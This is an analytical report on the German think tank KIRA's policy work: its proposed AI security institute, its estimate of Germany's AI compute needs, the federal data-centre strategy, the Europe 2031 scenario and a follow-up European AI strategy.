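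The government has announced a second phase in which the institute will grow and take on more subjects. In July the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the permanent legal form. Pralle and colleagues still listed the legal form, the financial rules and the exact remit as open when they updated their account in mid-October, and all three probably remained open in early December. The permanent location is also undecided. Saarland has offered to pay the rent for a while if the institute moves to Saarbrücken, and Bavaria has campaigned for Munich.

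| | KIRA's proposal | The government's institute |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory powers | None | None |
| Subject | Threats to national security | Cyber risks and loss of control at first, later also the opportunities of AI |
| Audience | The federal government | The government, later also business and civil society |
| Organisation | Independent federal GmbH | Nucleus in the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, permanent form open |
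| Pay | Exemption from the limit | Open |
| Budget | About €60 million a year | Unclear |

So far, the government has adopted the purpose of KIRA's proposed institute but not its structure. The difference matters most for access to models. KIRA wanted to keep the institute separate from the Federal Network Agency so that developers would trust it, but the agency now runs half of it. The BSI has stated that the institute will not regulate anyone, but developers may still wonder who else at the agencies can read their files. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and keep details about particular developers confidential, but this will be difficult as long as the agencies' own staff do the institute's work.

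Pay is the other weak point. Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger wants "top expertise from world-class experts", but the two agencies pay ordinary public-sector salaries. The provisional arrangement may be better than KIRA's plan for handling classified material, since the BSI already works with state secrets, while a new company would have to wait for access.

A temporary structure has the clear advantage of speed. The nucleus was working by early August, two months after the decision, while a GmbH with special pay rules would first have needed a law. The main test of KIRA's design is therefore the second phase, when the government must choose between a company like SPRIND and a permanent place inside the existing agencies.

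KIRA's role in the June decision is unclear. Pralle and colleagues trace the institute to the Seoul statement and the British example, which were also two of Fox and Leicht's main arguments, but officials knew about both without KIRA's help. The government had the paper for over a year and acted only after Mythos had made the lack of expertise a public embarrassment. KIRA may have made it easier to act quickly then, because the government already had a worked-out proposal. If so, the ministries took little from it beyond the idea of an advisory institute without powers, which the British model already offered.

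## The study of Germany's AI computing capacity

In September 2025 the federal digital ministry held a public consultation on a national data-centre strategy, and KIRA took part with a study, according to Lobbyregister's *Ausbau von KI-Rechenkapazität* (2026). The study, KIRA's second paper to the government that year, was *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* by Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025). It estimated how much compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models) Germany would need by the end of 2028. KIRA submitted it on 21 September and published a revised edition with the same title, by Fox, Schnitzer and Privitera (2025), in October.

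Monika Schnitzer is a professor at LMU Munich and chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, which assesses the economy for the government. Her name probably brought the study more attention in the ministries than two KIRA employees could have attracted alone. The study is a KIRA publication, not a Council report. The authors do not say who wrote which part, and the contact address is Fox's.

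The main estimates are the same in both editions. The October edition tones down several claims and makes some targets easier. For example, the middle strategy had called for permits in under a year and now allows 12 to 18 months for planning and permits. The October edition also adds a reply to critics who consider Germany's largest planned AI data centre oversized.

### Training, inference and sovereign compute

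AI needs compute for training, which sets a model's parameters, and for inference, which means running the finished model. A tax office that uses a model to sort a thousand letters needs compute for inference on each letter, but it doesn't train the model.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable models, currently takes a very large number of chips in one place. Inference, which means running a trained model, can be done in smaller data centres across the country, often on older chips. Some uses, such as controlling a robot on a production line, need a data centre nearby to keep delays short. Newer "reasoning" models give better answers when they use more compute per question, so even a country that only uses foreign models will need more chips.

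Fox and colleagues call compute "sovereign" if the data centre is in Germany or elsewhere in the EU and a German or European organisation runs it. The data centre that the Berlin start-up Lyceum plans to open in Denmark would therefore qualify, while an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt does not. Fox and colleagues disregard where the chips come from because they consider competitive, purely European chip production unrealistic in the next few years.

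This definition is practical, but it leaves some dependence in place. A foreign government cannot easily switch off chips that a German company has already installed, but it can block sales of the next generation. The authors acknowledge that sovereign data centres also have drawbacks. The big American cloud companies offer software that makes it much easier to build an AI product, and a new data centre can cost more than a single company can raise.

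The first edition listed short delays and attracting talent as advantages of sovereign data centres. The authors corrected this in October because any data centre on German soil has these advantages, whoever runs it. The remaining arguments for sovereignty are control over sensitive data, protection against sabotage, bargaining power with other states and keeping the profits in Europe.

The authors recommend at least 200,000 H100 equivalents of sovereign capacity by 2028. This unit expresses the computing capacity of any AI chip as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The authors admit that the exact need is hard to determine, and their appendix contains no calculation for this figure.

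### What Germany has and what it plans

Germany has less than 2% of the world's AI compute, according to Fox and colleagues. The share is approximate because their data, from Epoch AI, cover only about 10–20% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers. The six German systems they list add up to about 27,000 H100 equivalents, nearly 24,000 of them in the Jupiter supercomputer in Jülich. Colossus, xAI's computer in Memphis, had about 275,000 in mid-2025.

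If every known German project goes ahead, the country would have at most 225,000 H100 equivalents within two to three years. The study projects that the world will have about 225 million by the end of 2028, which would leave Germany with 0.1% of the total.

The largest German project is an AI gigafactory, a big data centre for training and inference that the EU would help to fund. The EU planned up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and estimated that each would cost €3–5 billion to build. Public money would cover up to 35% of the construction costs, and private investors would pay the rest and all the running costs. Leading German companies failed to agree on a joint bid, so Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group and several others expressed interest separately. Xinhua reported that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke in November 2026 of seven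 gigafactories for about €30 billion.

According to the study, a gigafactory would be at least 50 times smaller than the largest clusters announced worldwide. Four of the clusters it lists would have 5.1 million H100 equivalents each, and one in Abu Dhabi would have 20 million. The comparison counts the gigafactory's 100,000 chips as H100s, a model from 2022. But by the study's estimate, a gigafactory would open in 2027 at the earliest, and its operator would be unlikely to fill it with chips that old. With Nvidia's GB200 chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s by the study's count, it would be 20 times smaller than the 5.1-million clusters. With the Rubin chips planned for a supercomputer near Munich, it would be about nine times smaller. The same correction would raise the study's figure of "at most 225,000" for Germany to roughly 380,000 or more.

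Announced figures can also overstate computing capacity. The September edition listed xAI's Colossus 2 with 2.2 million H100 equivalents for 2026. By September 2026 it was the largest AI data centre in operation, but Epoch AI estimated its computing equipment at 946 megawatts, or about 1.1 million H100 equivalents by the study's own conversion. A German gigafactory would still be much smaller than Colossus 2, but by a factor of less than 50.

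### How the study arrives at 4.3 million

The appendix first estimates Germany's total demand for inference and for training specialised models, such as one for a branch of industry. It leaves out frontier models at this stage. Fox and colleagues start from 1.6 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre power in 2025, a figure from the consultancy Deloitte. They let it grow by 27% a year, the medium forecast in a model that McKinsey built for the British government:

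1.6 GW × 1.27^4 ≈ 4.2 GW

They then convert power into chips. An Nvidia B200 draws 1,000 watts. Other hardware roughly doubles that (a factor of 2.03), and cooling and other losses add a tenth, which makes 2.23 kilowatts per chip:

4.2 GW ÷ 2.23 kW ≈ 1.9 million B200 chips

A B200 performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at low precision and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one B200 counts as 2.27 H100s. At that ratio, the total is about 4.3 million H100 equivalents.

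The low strategy covers 20% of this demand inside Germany, which requires about 850,000 H100 equivalents and 0.8 GW. The middle strategy covers 80%, which requires 3.4 million H100 equivalents and 3.4 GW. German users would have to rent the rest from foreign cloud companies or do without it. Both percentages are political choices rather than results of the model.

The starting value matters most. The study treats Deloitte's 1.6 GW as present demand for AI, but that figure covers data centres whose construction makes them suitable for AI, whether or not they run any. Converted in the same way, 1.6 GW would equal 1.6 million H100 equivalents. But if Germany has under 2% of the roughly 10 million in the study's worldwide count, it has fewer than 200,000, so most of the 1.6 GW must be running ordinary servers.

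The federal government's data-centre strategy, the *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, adopted on 18 March 2026, gives a lower figure. It cites the research institute Borderstep, which puts the data centres actually used for AI or other high-performance computing at just under 500 megawatts. The table shows how changing one or two assumptions affects the result.

| Assumptions | Demand at the end of 2028 | 20% in Germany | 80% in Germany |
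|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 4.2 GW | 850,000 | 3.4 million |
| Growth of 24.5% a year, as Deloitte expects | 3.8 GW | 780,000 | 3.1 million |
| Three years of growth, not four | 3.3 GW | 670,000 | 2.7 million |
| Start from 0.5 GW | 1.3 GW | 260,000 | 1.1 million |
| Start from 0.5 GW, growth of 65% a year | 3.7 GW | 750,000 | 3.0 million |

The third row is there because the 1.6 GW figure is for 2025, and the end of 2025 is only three years before the end of 2028. With Borderstep's figure, the low strategy needs 260,000 H100 equivalents, barely more than the projects already planned would provide. The study's conclusion that Germany must build far more even at low ambition would no longer hold.

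But 27% is also a cautious growth rate. The authors assume elsewhere that world production of AI chips grows by 65% a year. If German demand grew that fast from the lower starting point, it would reach 3.7 GW, close to their result. The study's result may therefore be about right because two errors cancel out, but the calculation alone can't show this.

### Adding frontier models

The high strategy comes to 6 million H100 equivalents and 5.9 GW. Fox and colleagues calculated this separately, rather than adding an allowance for frontier models to the middle strategy's 3.4 million. They started from the compute needed to train a single frontier model, which has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Assuming growth of 3.5 to 4 times a year, they expect a training run at the end of 2028 to take 1.5–2.3 × 10^28 operations.

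An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision they assume. In practice training uses about 40% of that, and the run lasts 258 days:

9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 258 × 86,400 ≈ 8.8 × 10^21 operations per chip

Dividing the training run by this number gives 1.7–2.6 million H100 equivalents. The study then adds chips for inference, assuming it will take 15%, 25% or 50% of all operations. Inference uses about 15% of a chip's theoretical performance, so it needs more chips than training for the same number of operations.

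| Share of inference | Chips for inference | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.8–1.2 million | 2.5–3.8 million |
| 25% | 1.5–2.3 million | 3.3–4.9 million |
| 50% | 4.6–6.9 million | 6.3–9.5 million |

The target of 6 million is the midpoint between the lowest total, 2.5 million, and the highest, 9.5 million. This is a crude way to choose a target, because the 50% case raises it. The midpoint for the 25% case is about 4.1 million.

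A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. If German frontier models replaced foreign ones, they would serve the same users, so the middle strategy's 3.4 million chips would already cover most of the inference. Adding only the chips for training gives a total of 5.1–6.0 million.

The number of chips Germany needs depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be. At the growth rates in the study, training a model one year behind the frontier takes only 500,000–650,000 H100 equivalents. Training at 8-bit precision would halve that number, because an H100 is twice as fast in that mode.

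### The forecasts against 2026 data

The study forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure covers sales rather than the total in use, but the study's forecast looks slightly low in comparison. At 2.5-fold growth, the world would have about 340 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2028, and Germany's 6 million would be 1.8% of that instead of 2.7%. The estimate of what Germany needs would stay the same, because it does not use the world total.

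The study's forecast for training compute has been less accurate. On its trend, a frontier model at the end of 2026 would take about 1.2–1.4 × 10^27 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent progress to better algorithms.

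By the study's own method, Jupiter could perform 10^26 operations in about four months. The estimate leaves out the many experiments that precede a final training run, so it does not show that Jülich could build a model like Claude, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But the estimate weakens the case for a single cluster of 3 million H100 equivalents, which the study suggests for the high strategy. Germany's greatest shortage may be of people who know how to train such a model.

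The study argues that cheaper training methods, such as DeepSeek's, do not remove the advantage of having more chips, because a richer competitor can use the same methods on a larger scale. Cheaper training also does not reduce the need for inference, and DeepSeek itself reportedly lacked the chips to offer its models as widely as it wanted.

### What each level would demand of the government

For each strategy, Fox and colleagues give examples of the political conditions it would need to succeed.

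| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the government sees AI | One digital topic among many, like electronic patient records | A change as large as the internet | An industrial revolution in fast motion |
| Planning and permits | A working group of the federal government and the states | 12–18 months, after changes to the law within half a year | Six months at most, through a law passed within weeks |
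| Public money for data centres and the wider AI sector | Low tens of billions of euros | Around €50 billion | Low hundreds of billions of euros |
| Coordination | A unit in one ministry | State secretaries, led by the head of the Chancellery | Ministers, led by the head of the Chancellery |

The study does not explain how the sums were calculated. The EU's cost estimate for a gigafactory is equivalent to €30,000–50,000 per chip. At that price, construction would cost about €11–19 billion for the low strategy, €45–75 billion for the middle one and €80–130 billion for the high one. The proposed public spending is therefore about as large as the full construction cost, although the EU plans to cover only 35% of a gigafactory with public money. Some of the difference would go to start-ups and research, but the study does not specify how much.

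The study does not openly choose a strategy, but it clearly favours the high one. It compares how each would fare if AI turned out to matter as much as the internet, the Industrial Revolution or the invention of farming, and only the high strategy gives Germany growth and sovereignty in all three cases. The comparison leaves out the risk that the high strategy fails. Germany could spend hundreds of billions and still not produce a competitive model, and the study warns elsewhere that data centres could stand underused if the rest of the AI sector stays weak. It suggests sharing the cost with other countries, an idea Fox later developed in his work on Europe.

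### Is one gigafactory enough for now?

Julia Hess took the opposite view in a May 2025 guest article for SZ Dossier headlined "Eine Gigafactory reicht vorerst" (one gigafactory is enough for now). She called for thinking prudently instead of big. Fox and colleagues cite her for the estimate that a gigafactory would really cost €6–8 billion. At that price, the high strategy would cost €160–210 billion to build.

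Uncertain demand is a good reason for such caution. The German government concedes that nobody knows how much compute the country will need, and cites a warning from the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank Interface that demand for training and inference could change considerably within a few years. AI chips also age quickly. A government that builds one gigafactory first can see who rents it before paying for the next. The collapse of the joint German bid may also be a sign that the companies doubted demand, since companies that expect plenty of customers usually find a way to share the profits.

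Electricity is the harder limit. Germany's data centres use about 21 terawatt-hours a year, 4% of the country's consumption. Running at full load all year, the middle strategy's data centres would use another 30 terawatt-hours. The high strategy's would use another 52, about a tenth of Germany's current consumption. A new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to International Energy Agency figures in the study. A project that applied in late 2025 might not get power until 2032, four years after the study's deadline.

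Fox and Schnitzer reply that even a strongly accelerated expansion carries little risk of oversupply, because a gigafactory would fall far short of the forecast demand. This argument is only as reliable as the forecast, and with Borderstep's starting value a gigafactory would cover a sizeable part of the capacity needed for the low strategy. Their comparison with clusters in Abu Dhabi or Texas does not support the argument either, since it does not measure how many German companies want to rent chips.

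Their better argument is that data centres take years to plan, so a government that waits for proof of demand will be late, and German companies would meanwhile depend on whatever foreign providers are willing to sell. Older chips also remain useful for inference, which limits the loss if demand grows slowly. This supports preparing sites, permits and grid connections now, which costs fairly little and keeps the option of expanding, but it does not yet support ordering 6 million chips.

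### Six recommendations and the federal strategy

The first recommendation is to expand capacity and to decide how far and for what purpose. The government responded with a target to double Germany's data-centre capacity and at least quadruple its AI capacity by 2030. It will also support at least one gigafactory as a partnership with private companies. But quadrupling AI capacity from 500 MW gives 2 GW, which Borderstep already expected for 2030. Steady growth towards the target would bring Germany to just over 1.1 GW at the end of 2028, more than in the study's low strategy but only a third of the capacity in the middle one.

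The second recommendation is to put one body in charge, such as an AI infrastructure board in the Chancellery, and to secure the supply of American chips. The federal government has no plans for such a board and leaves the monitoring to the digital ministry. It wants at least some of the chips in the gigafactories to come from a European designer, but plans no measure to secure American ones. This is a gap, because the government itself says Europe has no competitive processor cores or memory.

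On energy, the third subject, both want data centres compensated for the carbon costs in their electricity price. The coalition agreement had already promised this, so KIRA can't claim credit for it. Fox and colleagues also wanted a reduced industrial electricity price and suggested tax breaks. The government instead continues its general subsidies for grid costs and renewable energy. It also emphasises the environment far more than the study does, with measures on waste heat, water and renewable power.

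The study's proposals and the government's plans are closest on permits, the fourth subject. The study proposes "special compute zones", for example on old industrial sites with a grid connection. One authority would be responsible for each zone, and a project would count as approved if the authority raised no reasoned objection within three to six months. The government will develop a concept for preferred sites, including former power stations and mines, with preferential rules, but it sets no deadline and does not mention automatic approval. The study and the government both support flexible grid contracts, under which a data centre gets its connection sooner if it accepts limits on its consumption.

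The fifth recommendation is that data centres that run frontier models or serve critical infrastructure should reach security level 4, or level 5 in the most sensitive cases, on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Data centres at these levels are meant to withstand attacks by states. The levels are much stricter than the standard in the EU Code of Practice, and no data centre in the world meets them yet. Fox and colleagues therefore ask for state-funded research and pilot projects, and for government specialists to share confidential warnings with operators. They add that without this security, foreign governments might forbid companies to run their best models in Germany.

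The government promises more research and international cooperation on security, but sets no required level for commercial AI data centres. The study had said that the BSI and research institutions should take an active part in developing, implementing and checking international security standards. The government uses almost the same German words, but says only that it "welcomes" this.

The sixth recommendation is to strengthen the companies and researchers who would use the compute. Both documents propose making the state an early major customer for European providers. The government plans to buy a sovereign cloud platform for AI in public administration and to press for simpler procurement rules in the EU. It does not adopt the study's proposals to guarantee the purchase of part of a new data centre's capacity or to make visas easier to get.

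Few of the government's measures commit it to much. Many consist of examining, proposing or discussing something, and all those that cost extra money depend on future budgets. Even the study's lowest level of ambition assumes more than €10 billion.

The strategy also cites KIRA by name as a source on future demand. It gives the 4.2 GW as KIRA's estimate for 2028 and the range from 0.8 to 5.9 GW as growth that KIRA "expects", although the study presents that range as a choice for the government. It lists Deloitte's forecast beside KIRA's as if the two were independent, but KIRA's starts from Deloitte's figure. The government used both to argue that Germany needs much more capacity, then set a 2030 target of less than half KIRA's estimate for 2028. KIRA's study thus helped justify the expansion and probably supplied a sentence on security, but did not determine its scale.

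## The Europe 2031 scenario and the strategy that followed

In KIRA's compute study, Fox and his co-authors suggested that Germany share the cost of AI infrastructure with other countries. Nine months later, on 11 June 2026, Fox and a group of researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of a Europe that invests too little in AI and loses control of its future. The main characters are Caroline Dubois, a French official in the European Commission's trade department, and Christian Vogt, a German founder in San Francisco. She tries to convince her colleagues that AI is advancing quickly, and he texts her about how far behind they are.

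The German edition of *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), dated 22 June, lists eight authors, one more than the website did at launch. The journalist Tom Chivers turned their draft into a story.

The website of Europe 2031 (2026) states that Fox and all other contributors took part in a personal capacity and that their views are not necessarily those of their employers. Most of them worked in their free time. The Arq Foundation, a Brussels think tank that employs two of the authors, covered costs such as the website and translation. The group took no money from the AI industry, although at the launch one author, Michiel Bakker, also worked at Google DeepMind and another, Judith Dada, was a partner in a venture capital fund.

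Privitera only gave help and feedback. Europe 2031 credits Leicht with strategic input that heavily shaped the final storyline, but he was probably working mainly for Carnegie by then, so his contribution is not evidence of KIRA's involvement either.

### From a shortage of chips to a divided Union

*Europe 2031* retells real events up to June 2026. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many Europeans concluded that they could catch up without huge data centres. *Europe 2031* argues that this was a mistake, because a company with more chips can also find efficient methods more easily. A month later the EU announced a €200 billion AI fund, most of it existing money and hoped-for private investment. American technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI driven irrelevance*. In August OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed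 many users, and talk of an "AI bubble" spread in Brussels.

What follows, from August 2026, is invented, though some steps have precedents.

| Year | What happens in the scenario | Real precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Criminals use a freely available model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos for a wave of ransomware. It hits organisations that had switched to weaker European AI. | Mythos's hacking abilities |
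| 2028 | Washington forces the Netherlands to stop selling older chip-making machines to China. | Dutch limits on some of these exports since 2023, under US pressure |
| 2029 | The US rations frontier AI by country and halves the compute that its cloud companies supply to most of Europe. | US export rules of January 2025 that sorted countries into three tiers |
| 2030 | Foreign companies buy up European carmakers, unemployment and public debt rise, and the EU begins to fragment. | None on this scale |
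| 2031 | Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines. | None |

The figures behind the scenario's starting point are fairly solid. *Europe 2031* puts Europe at 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States at 80%. The Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* gives the same figure for Europe and roughly 75% for the US, but it is not independent confirmation, because three of the scenario's authors helped write it. The 5% appears to include data centres in Europe that American companies run. Europe's share would be smaller under the definition of "sovereign" compute in KIRA's study.

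Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* starts from ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It assumes that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. In theory, they could produce AI chips with a total power demand of 780–870 gigawatts (GW) from 2026 onwards. If only half of this capacity went into AI chips, the result would be 390–430 GW. The scenario's figure of 373 GW is therefore physically possible. Whether it is likely depends on other bottlenecks, such as memory chips, and on whether anyone can pay for the data centres and supply them with electricity.

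None of these figures implies that the US will ration access. Its government would first have to decide that denying Europe the best models is worth the lost revenue and the damage to its alliances. The tiered rules of 2025 make rationing plausible, since they put Poland and several other EU members in the second tier. But those rules concerned chips, and the Trump administration dropped them within months.

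In the story, the EU tries to respond with its "trade bazooka", a law that allows it to restrict trade with a country that puts economic pressure on a member state, but the vote falls short of the necessary majority. European growth then drops far behind America's, because European firms adopt AI later and get less of it. How bad this would be depends on how much AI adds to growth. Europe 2031 forecasts an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's within a few years.

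The scenario also depends on all five steps in the table happening. If each had a 60% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about an 8% chance. Europe 2031 says that it is not a prediction and that only the kind of future it describes has to be plausible. That is a fair defence, because Europe could lose influence in many other ways, but it means that readers cannot use the story to judge how likely the decline is.

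### What the authors recommend

Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) ends with five recommendations:

1. Invest on a scale without precedent in peacetime in energy, semiconductors and tens of gigawatts of data centres, with special economic zones and much faster permits. American companies should help build them, provided that the sites stay under European jurisdiction and Europe gets guaranteed access to frontier AI.
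2. Form a small coalition of AI middle powers. The Netherlands, Germany and France would join with countries such as Norway, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea and use their combined position in the supply chain to negotiate.
3. Reform labour markets on the Danish model, so that companies can reorganise around AI while displaced workers receive retraining and income support.
4. Build on Europe's strengths in robotics and industrial AI, for example by screening foreign takeovers and giving European developers access to industrial data.
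5. Offer voters a positive vision of what AI can do for society. The authors admit that they have not written one.

Leicht's influence is clearest in the second recommendation, since middle powers are his field of research. The first recommendation departs from sovereign compute in KIRA's study by accepting American-run data centres in return for contractual rights. This would be cheaper for European taxpayers, but access would depend on whether Washington lets the companies keep their promises.

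### How far the scenario travelled

*Europe 2031* reached a far larger audience than a policy paper normally does. Tech Defused's *Europe 2031 scenario goes viral and refocuses debate on EU AI sovereignty* reported that it circulated widely in EU policy circles and on social media. The Pakistani broadcaster ARY News covered it in *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained*, which quotes a comment on it by Nicolás Casares, a Spanish member of the European Parliament.

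Some of the other evidence comes from people close to the project. Semafor covered the scenario on the day it appeared, but Chivers works for Semafor's newsletter. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), which says the scenario was debated intensely in Europe's capitals, is an announcement for a workshop that Fox gave. The authors also had help with communications and media outreach, which they call instrumental in reaching their intended audience.

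It also helped that on 12 June, the day after publication, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

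The order showed that Washington can cut Europeans off from a leading model overnight, a possibility that had been easy to dismiss as fiction. It is weaker evidence for the scenario's rationing in 2029, which results from a worldwide shortage of compute and favours some allies over others. The actual ban applied to foreigners in general and lasted less than three weeks.

### Safety, deregulation and failed deals

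Some critics complain that *Europe 2031* neglects AI safety. Although Fox helped write the International AI Safety Report, loss of control and biological weapons play almost no part in the scenario, where the disaster is that Europe falls behind. A minister who reads it may conclude that Europe is too far behind to keep safety rules, and a Europe that builds as fast as it can might put more pressure on American and Chinese developers to hurry.

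The authors reply that the narrow focus was deliberate. They think a Europe without leverage cannot make anyone build safer AI, and that a stronger Europe would use its influence more responsibly than the US or China. They also support the Code of Practice and acknowledge that some of the subjects they left out may be more pressing.

Another answer, from co-author Alex Petropoulos, is that the world can build only a limited number of data centres each year, so the choice is how many of them are in the US. If so, a data centre in Europe replaces one elsewhere and does not speed up AI as a whole. This is plausible for the next year or two, while chip factories are the bottleneck. It is less convincing over five years, because the authors' first recommendation includes investment in semiconductors, which would raise the limit.

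The claim that leverage leads to safety also has a gap. According to the second recommendation, the coalition could use its leverage to secure access to frontier AI *or* to demand safer models. A government that has just bargained for access to an American model will be reluctant to complain about its safety.

*Europe 2031: A Response and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a political objection. American technology companies already lobby hard in Brussels, and the US government has called for the EU to suspend the AI Act. A frightening story about Europe's weakness may help them argue for deregulation. In the worst case, Europe would give up its ability to govern AI and get little more than a larger market for American products.

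This is a serious risk for a proposal that includes special zones and radically simpler permits. To limit it, the proposal would keep the data centres under European jurisdiction, and it calls for faster building permits rather than weaker rules for AI models. But a government might adopt only one half of the proposal, and simpler permits are much easier to obtain than guaranteed access.

Tech Defused points out that several of the deals in the scenario have since faltered, including Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI, OpenAI's $300 billion computing contract with Oracle, and a data-centre project in Texas. If American companies have promised more than they can pay for, European caution may prove wise, because a Europe that had borrowed heavily to catch up could be left with expensive chips in a falling market. Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about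 consequences of European inaction* notes that the authors dismiss doubts about whether AI will be profitable.

Europe 2031 does at least describe the doubts. In the story, the deals remind people in Brussels of the credit default swaps of 2007, financial contracts that helped cause the 2008 crisis. The authors' general reply that exact events are not the point works well here, because total investment matters more than any single contract. Epoch AI's figures on chip sales suggest that the boom has survived these setbacks so far.

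### The Transformative AI Strategy for Europe

*Europe 2031* contains five recommendations and little detail on how to carry them out. The follow-up, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026), was published on 14 September and contains more than 40 recommendations. Its contributors began work in May, before the scenario came out, so it is not simply a response to the scenario's success.

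Monika Schnitzer, who had co-written KIRA's compute study, convened the group. Its Senior Expert Council includes the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar, and Bengio. Seven research leads oversaw the drafting, including Fox of KIRA and Leicht of Carnegie.

As Editorial Lead, Privitera resolved disagreements about the content and takes final responsibility for it, so he had more say over this text than over the Safety Report, where Bengio made the final decisions. But *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* states that contributors took part in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse all of it. Vestager's or Bengio's name on the list therefore does not prove that they support a particular measure. KIRA as an organisation may not support every measure either, although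 its director and its policy lead shaped the text.

The project took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions. It may have taken money from foundations, which provide most of KIRA's income. A few industry experts commented on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the other contributors could ignore their comments. Bakker is listed under MIT alone, without the asterisk that apparently marks people from industry, so he may have left Google DeepMind since June.

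trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), an Austrian news agency report, lists the main measures. Member states should form an alliance to secure supply chains, bring leading AI expertise and technology into European institutions, and make it easier to build data centres. They should also protect critical infrastructure against AI-enabled threats and make Europe the world leader in testing and security technology.

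According to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*, the alliance would use Europe's position in the supply chain, above all ASML's machines, as a bargaining tool. Only ASML can supply EUV machines, so a threat to withhold them would be taken seriously. But ASML makes important parts of them in California, and Washington could retaliate by blocking those parts. *The geopolitics of AGI* also warns that political sensitivities limit how Europe can use such leverage.

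### Fifteen per cent of the world's compute

The contributors want Europe to raise its share of the world's AI compute from about 5% to 15% by 2030. Schnitzer said Europe would need 45 GW of additional power for data centres and about €1.3 trillion of investment, which European companies could not raise alone. If the 45 GW figure refers to the 15% target, it implies a world total of roughly 300 GW in 2030, which fits the scenario's forecast.

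Tripling Europe's share would require far more than tripling its compute, because the world total is growing as well. *Europe 2031* puts Europe's AI compute at 1.4 GW in 2025, so another 45 GW would mean more than a thirtyfold increase. Running at full load all year, the new data centres would use about 394 terawatt-hours of electricity, or three quarters of Germany's current consumption.

The investment works out at about €29 billion per gigawatt. The most ambitious strategy in KIRA's 2025 study would cost only €14–22 billion per gigawatt by the EU's estimate for gigafactories, but €27–36 billion by the higher estimate from Julia Hess, who thought one gigafactory was enough for now. Schnitzer's new figure is therefore much closer to Hess's estimate than to the EU's, unless it also covers power stations and grids.

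The recommendations are for the member states as well as the Commission. Germany would have to carry out many of them itself, because permits, grid connections and the protection of hospitals and waterworks are largely national responsibilities. The call for AI expertise in public institutions overlaps with KIRA's proposal for an AI Security Institute.

Germany accounts for about a quarter of the EU's economic output, and a matching share of the 45 GW would be about 11 GW by 2030. The federal government's target of quadrupling AI capacity implies roughly 2 GW. Germany would need to build more than five times as much as planned, or other countries would have to make up the difference.

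### What it says on safety

The strategy puts much more emphasis on safety than *Europe 2031* does. Its introduction names AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control as threats to Europe, and one of its three main parts is about safety. The other two cover access to frontier AI and economic strength.

The safety measures in the news agency's summary would mostly prepare Europe for dangerous AI made elsewhere. Hospital networks need protection no matter who built the model that attacks them, and a strong European testing industry could supply the independent evaluators that the Code of Practice requires. But neither measure would stop a developer in California from training a model it cannot control. To do that, Europe would need either the AI Office's legal powers or the leverage that the alliance is supposed to create.

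The contributors left out military AI, the distribution of AI's gains, the environment, child safety and what a healthy democracy might look like, though they acknowledge that these topics are important. The last omission is striking because the head of KIRA edited the text, and KIRA's registered purpose is to inform people about AI's possible dangers to democracy.

Safety became more prominent than the contributors could have planned because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on the weekend before publication. A spokesman for Digital Minister Wildberger, responding to that debate and not to the strategy, told the news agency AFP that the ministry did not consider a halt to AI development in Europe viable.

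### Should Europe compete at the frontier?

Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on digital change, argues that Europe should not join this race. There is a good case for staying out. Frontier models lose their lead within months, so a country that waits can often rent or download a model nearly as good at a fraction of the cost. Europe could spend the money it saves on using AI well in its factories and hospitals. It would also avoid becoming a third competitor in a race that gives each side a reason to cut corners on safety.

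*Europe 2031* suggests, however, that waiting works only as long as others are willing to sell. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June supports this point. A company that had built its customer service around Fable would have had to replace it at once, and a hospital using it to find security holes would have lost its best defence.

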